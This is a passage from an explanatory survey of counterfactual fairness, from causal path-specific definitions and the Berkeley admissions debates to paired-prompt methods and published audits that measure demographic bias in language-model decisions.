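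Kusner and colleagues consider such a gap acceptable if applicants control which department they choose. The original investigators also cleared the admissions committee but, according to Bhadane and colleagues, attributed the gap to biases in society. Someone who thinks that schools wrongly steer women away from certain subjects could draw the same causal graph as Kusner and colleagues and still call the path through department unfair.

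### Fairness along some paths

Path-specific fairness forbids only the effects of A that travel along causal paths judged unfair. Suppose only the direct path from sex to the decision is unfair. For an applicant of sex a who applied to department d, the version in the appendix by Kusner and colleagues requires

P(Ŷ_A←a,D←d(U) = y | D = d, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′,D←d(U) = y | D = d, A = a)

for every y and every a′. The only change from the original definition is the extra subscript D←d, which keeps the applicant in the same department when we change their sex. The two invented departments satisfy this requirement.

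It also detects an executive's bias when the salaries pass the original test because women's better performance offsets that bias. If we hold performance fixed, every woman would have earned one unit more as a man.

Holding a variable fixed is not enough if it lies on both fair and unfair paths. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) imagine a construction firm that gives applicants a strength test. They consider it fair for sex to affect hiring through strength, but not directly or through the number of children an applicant has. Having children may also affect the test result, so the counterfactual score must reflect the number of children the applicant would have had as a member of the other sex, with the direct effect of sex on strength unchanged.

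In general, each arrow leaving A carries either the actual value a or the imagined value a′. Loftus and colleagues write one such prediction as

Ŷ(a′, X₁(a′, X₂(a)), X₂(a)).

Here X₂ keeps its actual value, and X₁ is recomputed with A set to a′ and X₂ unchanged. The predictor then receives a′, the recomputed X₁ and the actual X₂.

### Sceptics and optimists

Somebody has to decide which paths are unfair, and a large graph may contain paths that nobody has considered. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) describes two defaults. A sceptic objects to every path from A to the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable, meaning one that A influences in a way we accept. Department could be a resolving variable at Berkeley. The other default, which the paper calls the benevolent viewpoint, is to accept every path unless it passes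 through a proxy, such as a name, that we think should not affect the prediction.

The sceptic's standard is the absence of unresolved discrimination, meaning that no path reaches the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on observed frequencies can check this in general. The benevolent standard is the absence of proxy discrimination, which for a proxy P means

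P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

Suppose a feature is X = A + 2P + N, where A is the protected attribute, P is its proxy and N is noise. The predictor Ŷ = X − 2P equals A + N, so setting P to a different value does not change it. The predictor therefore shows no proxy discrimination, even though it rises by 1 when A goes from 0 to 1. A predictor can pass this test and still fail counterfactual fairness because the test allows effects of A that don't pass through the proxy.

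The term "proxy discrimination" also needs careful reading in other papers. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys earlier uses and finds no single clear definition. Some uses depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

### Removing an unfair effect

Nabi and Shpitser take their standard partly from a 1996 opinion by an American appeals court. The court said that the question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser read this as a question about the direct effect of changing the applicant's sex while keeping the applicant's actual job-related characteristics. For other cases, they leave the choice of causal paths to people who know the field. A strength test, for example, may be a fair reason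 to reject a builder but not an accountant.

Their method has three steps:

1. Choose how large an effect along the unfair paths to tolerate.
2. Fit the model that best matches the data among those that stay within this limit.
3. Predict from the fitted model, averaging over any variables whose distribution the constraint may have altered, since a new applicant's values for these come from the unfair world.

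(For the construction firm, the formula they give for the effect to remove is actually the one for the path through the strength test, which they accept.)

Nabi and Shpitser tried this on the COMPAS data, treating the effect of race through prior convictions as fair and its direct effect as unfair. Without a constraint, changing a defendant from white to black multiplied the odds of reoffending in the model by 1.3. Limiting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out reduced it to 64.0%. The small loss depends on treating the effect through prior convictions as fair, which they do only for illustration. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, much of the unfairness comes through prior convictions, and the constraint does not remove it.

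They also approximated the COMPAS score itself from convictions, age and sex, estimated a ratio of 2.1, and called the tool severely discriminatory. That conclusion is doubtful because, in their graph, race has no direct effect on a score calculated from those inputs alone. They fixed only the average score for each combination of inputs, so scores could still vary with race among people with the same inputs.

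Averaging over variables discards information about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct the variables instead. Suppose that

- M = 2A + e₁
- L = A + M + e₂
- Y = A + M + L

and that A affects M and Y unfairly, but L fairly. An applicant has A = 1, M = 3 and L = 5, so the uncorrected prediction is 9.

1. Infer the error terms: e₁ = 3 − 2 = 1, and e₂ = 5 − 1 − 3 = 1.
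2. Recompute M with A = 0, which gives 1.
3. Recompute L with the actual A = 1 but the corrected M, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
4. Predict Y with A = 0 and the corrected values, which gives 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

Setting A to 0 everywhere would have given 3. The difference of 1 is the effect of A that the modeller chose to allow.

For more complicated data, Chiappa and Gillam replace the error terms with latent variables that a neural network infers. They tested this on Berkeley data that they had altered to favour men. Predictions were 67.9% accurate when based on department alone and 71.6% accurate when based on department and sex. Removing the direct effect of sex would ideally give an accuracy of 67.9%, and their corrected predictions were 67.1% accurate.

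The Adult income data were harder. They removed the effect of sex, both direct and through marital status, and added a training penalty to make the network's latent variables independent of sex, as the causal model says they should be. As training went on, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.4%, and then to 74.0%, no better than a trivial classifier, because the penalty had by then destroyed the useful information too. Even the more accurate versions cannot have had the right counterfactuals, because of how people were selected for the Adult data.

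### Splitting a gap into three parts

An investigator who starts from existing decisions usually begins with a gap between two groups and wants to know where it comes from. *Causal Fairness Analysis* divides such a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Consider four admission rates, again invented:

1. Women's actual rate is 30%.
2. If the committee had treated the same women as men, but they had applied to the same departments, it would have been 34%.
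3. If their choice of department had changed as well, it would have been 46%.
4. Men's actual rate is 50%.

The direct effect is the step from 30% to 34%, and the indirect effect is the step from 34% to 46%. The last four points are the spurious effect, which arises because the men in the data differ from the women in ways that sex did not cause. The men might be older on average, for instance, and older applicants might do better.

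Let A = 1 for men, and let W stand for the variables between A and the outcome, such as department. Y₁ is the outcome with A set to 1, and Y₁,W₀ is the outcome with A set to 1 but W as it would have been with A = 0. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, give a compact form of the decomposition. Rearranged so that the terms add up, it is

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]
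= (E[Y₁,W₀ | A = 0] − E[Y₀ | A = 0]) (direct)
+ (E[Y₁ | A = 0] − E[Y₁,W₀ | A = 0]) (indirect)
+ (E[Y₁ | A = 1] − E[Y₁ | A = 0]) (spurious).

Counterfactual fairness constrains the first two parts together, for each individual, but not the third.

The averages in this formula require weaker assumptions than the individual version. *Causal Fairness Analysis* shows that an analyst can calculate them from ordinary data after sorting the variables into common causes and intermediate variables, without knowing the arrows within each set or the form of any equation. However, opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the average direct effect may be zero if one department favours men and another favours women.

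Even the averages are reliable only if no hidden factor influences both the intermediate variables and the outcome. The statistician William Kruskal raised this problem with the original Berkeley analysis, suggesting that an applicant's state of residence might be such a factor. Technical skill could be another. Suppose women apply to physics only if they are highly skilled, but only half of the male applicants are. The department admits 80% of skilled men, 40% of other men and 60% of women. It appears fair because it admits 60% of each sex, but every woman who applied would have had an 80% chance as a man.

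Bhadane and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis while allowing a hidden common cause of department and admission. They tested whether any model in which sex has no direct effect on admission could fit the figures from the six largest departments. Such models could fit them, but so could discriminatory ones. They conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley admissions is "undecidable" from these data, a weaker verdict than textbooks usually give.

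### Business necessity

American employment law draws similar distinctions through two doctrines under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The disparate treatment doctrine concerns employers who treat people differently because of a protected attribute, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* interprets it as a ban on direct effects. The disparate impact doctrine concerns practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another. An employer can defend such a practice by showing business necessity, meaning that the variable it relies on is relevant to the job.

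According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), disparate impact may cover a large gap between groups whether the gap is direct, indirect or spurious. It can therefore cover cases that counterfactual fairness does not, such as lenders rejecting applicants by postcode when race does not causally affect where people live.

In causal terms, business necessity is a list of permitted paths. Okanović and colleagues let the user name a set of necessary variables, and then permit any path from A that passes through at least one of them. Suppose sex can affect education, employment and salary, in that order. If the user names education, the method permits the path from sex through education to salary, and the path through education and then employment. It still forbids the direct path from sex to salary and the path through employment alone.

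Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use the same idea to connect demographic parity and predictive parity, two measures that usually conflict. Predictive parity, like calibration, tests whether a prediction means the same thing in both groups. They place the two measures on a spectrum, and a decision's position on it depends on how much of the disparity business necessity excuses. The parties to a dispute can then argue about a specific question, whether a given variable is necessary. Once they agree on the variables, they can calculate how much of the gap those variables leave unexplained.

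### Is there a separate thing to switch?

All of these calculations set A to a new value while something else stays the same. Some critics doubt that we can change race and sex in this way, even in imagination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), criticize modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a distinct mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the rest. The gas grill satisfies this assumption, since we can set the flame by hand and leave the knob alone. The Berkeley graph must satisfy it too, because separating the direct effect of sex from its effect through department means changing one arrow but not the other.

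Modularity fails if one variable partly consists in another. Being a parent, for example, consists in having a child rather than causing it, so nobody can remove a person's parenthood and leave the child in place. The critics claim that race and sex are partly like this. If being a woman in a particular society consists partly in facing certain expectations about what to study, then an arrow from sex to department treats two parts of the same thing as cause and effect.

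A modeller could respond that the variable refers only to physical sex, which is easier to treat as separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is what researchers usually mean, even when they label the variable "gender". But an admissions committee does not see chromosomes, and any bias it has is a response to what being a woman means socially, which is hard to separate.

The same objection appears in earlier work on law. According to Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the counterfactual model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in both law and social science. Neither work denies that discrimination happens. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest that researchers may need a different kind of diagram that shows what a social category is made of instead of what it causes.

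Kasirzadeh and Smart argue by elimination. They distinguish three views of race:

- Biological essentialists hold that races are natural kinds that people inherit.
- Racial sceptics hold that no races exist.
- Social constructivists hold that races exist because societies created them, through history and relations of power.

On the sceptical view, there is nothing to change. On the constructivist view, they say, race arguably cannot change independently of the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. They reject the remaining view, essentialism, as scientifically outdated.

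The step about constructivism is the weak one, because citizenship is also a social creation, yet most people understand what it would mean for someone to have been born a citizen of another country. A constructivist must therefore also claim that race, unlike citizenship, cannot be separated from the rest of a person's social position. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue for this claim directly, so the objection depends mostly on the argument from modularity.

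Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while all their other features remain the same, but the features that depend on race (A's descendants) change too. They ask how anyone knows which features do not depend on race, and that question still stands. A model that wrongly treats a feature as independent of race holds it fixed when it should change.

### Race as many changes at once

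Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be possible alone, although nobody could carry out all of them together. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, since calling an outcome unfair often means pointing to a plausible chain of events that leads from someone's race to that outcome. They cite Glymour and Glymour's 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes* in support.

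Nabi and Shpitser show how such shorthand can work with a medical example. Smoking exposes people to both nicotine and smoke. To ask about the effect of nicotine without the smoke, we can imagine somebody wearing a nicotine patch. Because we can change the two parts of "smoking" separately, a path-specific question about it has a clear meaning. For sex at Berkeley, one part might be what the committee reads on the application form, and another might be how teachers treated the applicant at school. Bhadane and colleagues report that Judea Pearl explains the direct effect this way, by imagining that female candidates keep their preferred departments but change the sex stated on the form.

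This is a good reply to anyone who says that such counterfactuals never make sense, but it makes the counterfactual depend on which specific changes we list. Changing how teachers treat a girl from the age of five may alter her exam score, while changing the sex on her application will not. A predictor can be fair under one list and unfair under another, so a school that reports a counterfactually fair predictor tells us little unless it also states which changes it considered.

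How much the critics' objection matters also depends on which definition of fairness is used. Suppose people disagree about whether the neighbourhood someone grew up in is an effect of race or part of what race is. A predictor that uses nothing affected by either race or neighbourhood satisfies the original definition whichever view is right. But a path-specific rule that permits race to affect the prediction through neighbourhood makes sense only if race and neighbourhood are distinct.

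### Names on job applications

A narrower reply is that only perceived race changes. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés that were otherwise comparable but had either a white-sounding or a black-sounding name. Employers called back the applicants with white-sounding names more often. Kusner and colleagues see such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, namely how others perceive it.

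The experiment avoids the problem of modularity because a name and a work history are separate items on a page, so the experimenter can change one without changing the other. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies for the same reason. They note that interventions on race or sex are notoriously hard to conceptualise for an individual and impossible in a randomised trial, whereas names and visual features are more manageable.

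Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no universally agreed perception of race, and that one must say what race is before discussing how people perceive it. This seems too strong as an objection to the experiment itself, because randomly assigning names can show an average difference in employers' responses without any theory of race. We need a theory to interpret that difference, for example when deciding whether employers were reacting to race, social class or both.

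The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Kusner and colleagues accept that nobody could carry out the full intervention on race, and Kilbertus and colleagues make no claim about effects on individuals. Kasirzadeh and Smart accept that counterfactuals are essential to some causal reasoning. They ask modellers who use counterfactuals for race to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning it into a single variable, but they do not call for a ban.

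Experiments with names nevertheless test much less than Definition 5 requires. They estimate an average effect, because an employer who had just read a résumé would notice a second copy under another name. They also hold the rest of the application fixed, so they measure a direct effect. If the law school changed only the name on an applicant's file, the college grades and exam score would still reflect any effects of years of unequal schooling. To ask what those grades would have been, one has to imagine a different childhood, and the critics say this larger counterfactual has no clear meaning.

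## How was the definition turned into a test for language models?

Most tests of counterfactual fairness in language models change only a demographic marker in a text, such as the name on a résumé. A marker can be any word, name, pronoun or dialect feature that signals a person's group. In a paired-prompt test, a tester gives the model two prompts that differ only in the marker and compares the outputs. The tester does not need a causal model of how the person's life, including their childhood, would have differed if they had belonged to another group.

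### Swapping words in comments

The method took shape in work on classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe one that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They took a list of 50 identity words from earlier research and, wherever one appeared in a comment, swapped it for others on the list. If Φ(x) is the set of altered versions of a comment x, their definition calls a classifier f counterfactually fair when

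|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x).

The test measures how far a classifier falls short by taking |f(x) − f(x′)|, the gap between its scores for a comment and an altered version, and averaging it over the altered versions of each comment and then over all comments. The average gap for an ordinary classifier was 0.14 on short non-toxic comments.

Some swaps should change the score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected most of them to come from toxic comments, so they focused on non-toxic comments, though they admit that this misses cases such as "black power" and "white power".

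Their attempts to close the gap show that a good result on this test can hide new problems. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder automatically reduces the gap to zero, but the resulting classifier gave both sentences about gay and straight people a 61% chance of being toxic. Penalizing score differences during training worked better. It lowered both sentences to 14% and the average gap to 0.002. But the new classifier missed 83 comments that the original had classified correctly, and corrected only 20 of the original's errors. Of the 83 missed comments, 27 had asymmetric counterfactuals. The penalty was also much less effective for identity words it had not covered in training, where the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

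### Comparing what a model writes

A language model that continues a text produces no toxicity score, and its continuation may differ each time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, therefore compared distributions of sentiment scores. They wrote ten sentence openings for each attribute (occupation, country or first name), such as "My friend is a baker, and we...", and varied the attribute in each. They generated 1,000 continuations of each prompt and used a classifier to score their sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

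Let S be the score after one prompt and S̃ the score after the other. Their measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance,

W₁ = average over τ of |P(S > τ) − P(S̃ > τ)|,

where the threshold τ ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose every continuation of one prompt scores 0.5, while half the continuations of the other score 0 and half score 1. The averages are equal, but the distance is 0.5. For "baker" and "accountant", the distance was 0.13 in GPT-2, an early language model that wrote more positively about bakers.

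Huang and colleagues average this distance over pairs of prompts with the same opening to get an individual measure. For a group measure, they pool all the continuations for one group and compare them with those for everyone. Pooling can hide differences, because one opening might produce warmer text about women and another warmer text about men.

They acknowledge that they depart from the original definition, because their causal graph represents the language model rather than the process that produced the data. They measure how the prompt affects the output, rather than how group membership affects a person's life. They also warn that a model can do well on their measure by ignoring the marker altogether. On news text, their strongest correction reduced the share of continuations relevant to the prompt from 17.9% to 5.9%.

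*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) brought the idea into HELM, a large benchmark for comparing language models. Its fairness tests alter existing test questions in several ways:

- replace Standard American English words with African American English equivalents;
- change pronouns and gendered words such as "grandfather";
- replace first names or last names with names associated with another group.

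HELM measures how much accuracy a model loses on the altered questions. This suits questions with a known right answer that the alteration does not affect. It is less useful for testing decisions such as whom to interview, which have no known right answer, and it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) cites HELM as an example of counterfactual evaluation, but describes the general method more strictly, as replacing identity terms and treating any change in the output as bias.

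### Building a test today

A current paired-prompt test has six steps:

1. Choose a task, and decide whether the answer should be the same for both groups. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, gives the example that a summary should not vary with a person's sex, whereas clinical advice sometimes should.
2. Write a base prompt, such as a job application followed by a request to answer yes or no.
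3. Make versions that differ only in the demographic marker.
4. Run the model several times on each version.
5. Score the outputs, by recording each decision or by applying a classifier to the text.
6. Compare the versions with each other, and with repeated runs of an unchanged prompt.

The third step is harder than it looks. Word lists take little effort to use, but early methods based on them changed only one word in a short sentence. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, extended the approach to replace several words at once and handle longer documents. Templates give the tester full control over the wording, but they tend to produce short, artificial sentences.

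A language model can also rewrite the text. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues gave a model real comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The model produced up to 16 rewrites of each comment. Software discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group, and human raters evaluated the best remaining one.

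One rewrite turned headscarves into yarmulkes and a Muslim woman into a Jewish man. Swapping words from a simple list would not have produced such consistent changes. But the rewrite changed the person's sex as well as their religion, so if a classifier scored the two versions differently, the tester could not tell which change caused the difference.

Rewriting was not clearly more reliable than using a word list. On comments about Islam, raters accepted 62% of the model's rewrites and 84.5% of the word-list substitutions. On three other topics the two methods did about equally well, although Fryer and colleagues tried only 20 substitutions per topic. They argue that the rewrites are more varied and so reveal more. For the comments about Islam, the score from a widely used toxicity classifier fell by 0.15 on average after a rewrite, but by only 0.08 after a substitution, which usually replaced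 Islam with Christianity. These averages cover only the versions that raters accepted, so they come from partly different sets of comments.

### Measuring the difference

The choice of measure depends on what the model produces.

- **Flip rate** is the share of prompt pairs in which the model's decision differs between the two versions.
- **Mean absolute score difference** is the average size of the gap between the two scores, as in the work of Garg and colleagues.
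- **Distance between sentiment distributions** is the Wasserstein-1 distance that Huang and colleagues used.
- **Text similarity** compares the wording or meaning of two outputs directly.

Bouchard adapts three standard similarity scores. BLEU counts the short phrases that two texts share. Cosine similarity compares lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence makes up a share r′ of one text and r″ of the other, the score is 2r′r″/(r′ + r″).

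Suppose one output is "then he drove his car to work" and the other is "then she drove her car to work". They share five of seven words in order, so ROUGE-L is 5/7, or about 0.71, even though the outputs are equivalent. Bouchard therefore recommends masking words such as "he" and "her" before calculating ROUGE-L or BLEU, which raises the score here to 1.

A flip rate can miss real effects. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out that if a marker lowers the probability of a yes from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still yes. They also asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the model's scores varied so widely between biographies that the shift rarely changed its answer.

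None of the four measures shows which group benefits. A tester needs a signed comparison to find that out, such as one group's rate of "yes" answers minus the other's.

### Would the answer have changed anyway?

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 job applications, each under two names that suggest different groups. Switching from the first name to the second changes 40 answers from yes to no and 38 from no to yes. The flip rate is 78 out of 1,000, or 7.8%. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates is only 2 out of 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, because the changes almost cancel out.

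The gap suggests that the model treats the groups alike, while the flip rate suggests that the name affects the decision for many applicants. But the flip rate can overstate the name's effect, because a language model that samples its answers sometimes gives different decisions for the same prompt. If two runs of an identical prompt disagree 6% of the time, most of the 78 flips would probably have happened without a new name. If the 6% also comes from 1,000 pairs, the remaining difference of 1.8 percentage points could be due to chance.

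Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out exactly how the two rates are related. For one application, let p be the probability of a yes under one name and q the probability under the other. A single run of each version gives different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for one name and 2q(1 − q) for the other. A little algebra then gives

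expected flip rate = average of the two repeat-run rates + (p − q)².

If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the repeat-run rates are 50% and 48%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. A new name that changes someone's chances by ten percentage points therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the average repeat-run rate of 49%.

A small excess can therefore hide large effects on individuals. If the 6% is an average over both names and the excess of 1.8 points is real, (p − q)² averages 0.018 across the applications. Changing the name might raise the chances of roughly half the applicants by about 13 points and lower those of the rest by the same amount. Or it might decide the outcome for 18 applicants and make no difference to the other 982. So although little of the 7.8% is due to the name, the test does not show that the model is fair.

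The direction of the flips is easier to test. If names made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so a split of 40 to 38 would be unsurprising. A split of 58 to 20 would give the same flip rate but would be strong evidence that the model favours one group.

### Back to equality of distributions

The original definition requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution in the actual and counterfactual worlds. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adapts this to prompts by replacing the person's observed record with the task and its context, and changing only the demographic expression. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability of a yes must be the same for both versions of every application (p = q).

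A single flip does not violate this requirement, because two runs can differ by chance even when p = q. Equal rates of yes across the groups are not enough to satisfy it.

To check one application, a tester has to estimate p and q separately by running each version many times. If both are near 0.5, 25 runs of each version leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points on the difference, which is as large as the 13-point effect in the example. Testers can detect an average effect across many applications with far fewer runs per application, but that is a weaker finding than the individual guarantee in the definition.

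The result can also depend on how the model is run. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely next piece of text. Suppose a model gives a one-word answer, yes or no, about an applicant, and the probability of yes is 0.95 under one name and 0.85 under the other. At temperature zero, it answers yes both times and satisfies the requirement. With ordinary sampling, it violates the requirement because a no is three times as likely under the second name.

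### How large the baseline is

The rate at which identical runs disagree varies too much for testers to reuse a rate from another study. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran six models repeatedly on 16 invented patient cases, using each model's default settings. Pairs of identical runs disagreed about a clinical action between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. For their main model, the rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, which the prompt gave no criteria for.

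Setting the temperature to zero removed all disagreement in three of the four models run on a local computer. A model run on an outside company's servers still gave conflicting answers 2.3% of the time when a prompt was repeated. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, found only two disagreements in 499 repeated pairs at temperature zero, or 0.4%. With that baseline, nearly all of a 7.8% flip rate would come from the changed prompt, but with a baseline of 23.7%, the same flip rate would be surprisingly low.

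Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the noise; in the main model, voting over five runs removed 39% of it. But this tests a system that votes, so it is fair only if the system in use also votes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) instead gives both versions of each case the same sampling seed, a number that fixes the random draws. It also reports the repeat-run rate and the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

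Measuring how a model reacts to harmless changes in wording requires rewording the prompt, not just repeating it. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) found in *BiAxisBias* that answers to questions about stereotypes were unstable 6.3% of the time over three identical calls, but 10.5% of the time over three equivalent wordings. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

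They therefore recommend comparing each demographic change with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. In their reanalysis of a medical dataset, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs would explain, but in 12 of those 14 the change could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing. They acknowledge that a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning, which would make real demographic effects harder to detect.

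The paraphrase baseline tests whether a model is especially sensitive to gender, which matters to a researcher trying to explain its behaviour. Repeated runs are the right baseline for the fairness requirement itself, because p = q must hold even for a model that is equally sensitive to everything else. If a different name would have turned an applicant's rejection into an acceptance, the name still affected the decision, even if rewording a sentence would have done the same.

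### LangFair

Two recent tools automate much of this procedure. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) built *LangFair*, a Python package, at the American healthcare company CVS Health. Users supply prompts from their own application, because results on a standard benchmark may not carry over to it. For tasks that generate text, the package then works as follows:

1. Search the prompts for words that refer to protected groups.
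2. If there are any, create versions of those prompts for each group and collect the model's responses.
3. Calculate the sentiment distance and text similarity between groups, along with separate measures of toxicity and stereotyping.

If the search finds no such words, the package classifies the application as satisfying fairness through unawareness, and its automatic evaluation skips the counterfactual measures. This saves effort but brings back the old weakness of unawareness, since a prompt can reveal someone's race without using any word on the list. Users can supply their own word lists, but they must know which clues to include.

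CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* demonstrates the LangFair package on a collection of text openings, 246 of which contained words for racial groups. LangFair made white, black, Hispanic and Asian versions of each of these and collected one response to each version. Across the six pairs of groups, the sentiment distance ranged from 0.005 to 0.012, close to zero. ROUGE-L ranged from 0.23 to 0.28, where 1 would mean identical wording.

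The low similarity may mean very little, even though it looks alarming beside the tiny sentiment distance. The demonstration used a temperature of 1, so two responses to the same opening might have differed just as much, but it included no repeated runs to check this. CVS Health recommends using at least 1,000 prompts containing group words, or generating more responses to each prompt if there are fewer prompts. The default of 25 responses per prompt would provide the repeated runs needed for this comparison.

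### CAFFE

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, which takes its test case format from an international software testing standard. The table shows the parts of a test case, with the paper's example for each part where there is one.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for the test |
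| Prompt intent | Ask a neutral question |
| Context and history | No earlier conversation |
| Test steps | Generate prompts, collect responses, evaluate them |
| Prompts | Two questions about emotional sensitivity, one naming gay men and one naming straight men |
| Expected fairness level | Similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Actual fairness level | The similarity measured |
| Status | Pass or fail |
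| Test environment | GPT-4o mini, reached through its programming interface |

Recording all this makes a test easier to repeat and to dispute, since another tester can see which threshold and settings produced a failure. Parziale and colleagues took 1,508 pairs of sentences from an existing collection of stereotypes and reduced each pair to a topic and two groups. They then had GPT-4o mini write 12 pairs of prompts for each type of request about each combination.

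They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on a sample of 10,858 prompt pairs, with a stricter threshold of 0.9. When they measured similarity with latent semantic analysis, an older method based on which words tend to occur together, GPT-4o mini failed on 75% of pairs, Llama 2 on 93% and Mistral 7B on 88.5%. When they used BERT, a neural network that represents the meaning of text, each model failed on fewer than 10% of pairs.

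Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most failures. That is a poor reason without an independent way to know which responses were unfair, since it would also favor a measure that failed every pair. In a further evaluation, they compared CAFFE with METAL, an earlier testing framework. For Llama 2 on toxicity detection, CAFFE's failure rate was 94%, against about 32% in METAL's published results. They interpret this as greater sensitivity, but the frameworks used different prompts and criteria. They also collected only one response per prompt from each model in that evaluation, so we can't tell how often two responses to the same prompt would have failed the test.

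Many of the prompts may also be asymmetric in Garg and colleagues' sense. For example, one prompt is a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men, and its counterpart is the same question about straight men. A good answer to the first might discuss homophobia, which would be out of place in an answer to the second. Parziale and colleagues accept that different responses can both be appropriate and leave the final judgement to the human tester.

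## What have these tests found in language models?

In recent tests, changing a person's name or stated group has usually altered a language model's decisions only slightly on average. Any difference most often favours women and ethnic minorities, but its size depends heavily on how the tester asks. Many individual decisions can also change even when the average difference is small.

### Decisions about applicants

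Anthropic ran an early broad test on Claude 2.0, which it has long since replaced. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe people awaiting 70 kinds of decisions, such as a job offer, a loan, parole or an organ transplant. Each description had blanks for age, race and gender. Filling them with nine ages, five races and three genders produced 9,450 prompts, all worded so that a yes favored the person.

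Each group's score was the difference between its log-odds of a yes and those for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups had positive scores, while people over 60 had negative ones. When the prompts gave a name instead of stating race and gender, the positive scores were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

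Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a design closer to the experiments economists have run on human recruiters. They took 6,006 real American job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair were identical except for their names, one distinctively white and the other distinctively Black. The researchers showed fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, one candidate at a time and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model evaluated all 24,024 pairs.

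The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among 108 large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. In a similar test of gender on 13 of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women, and two showed no clear difference. The largest gender gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

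Gao and colleagues also count the pairs in which only one candidate got a yes, which gives a flip rate for each model. The table shows the rates for six models.

| Model | Released | Gap in acceptance rates (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 0.16 for Black names | 11.7% |
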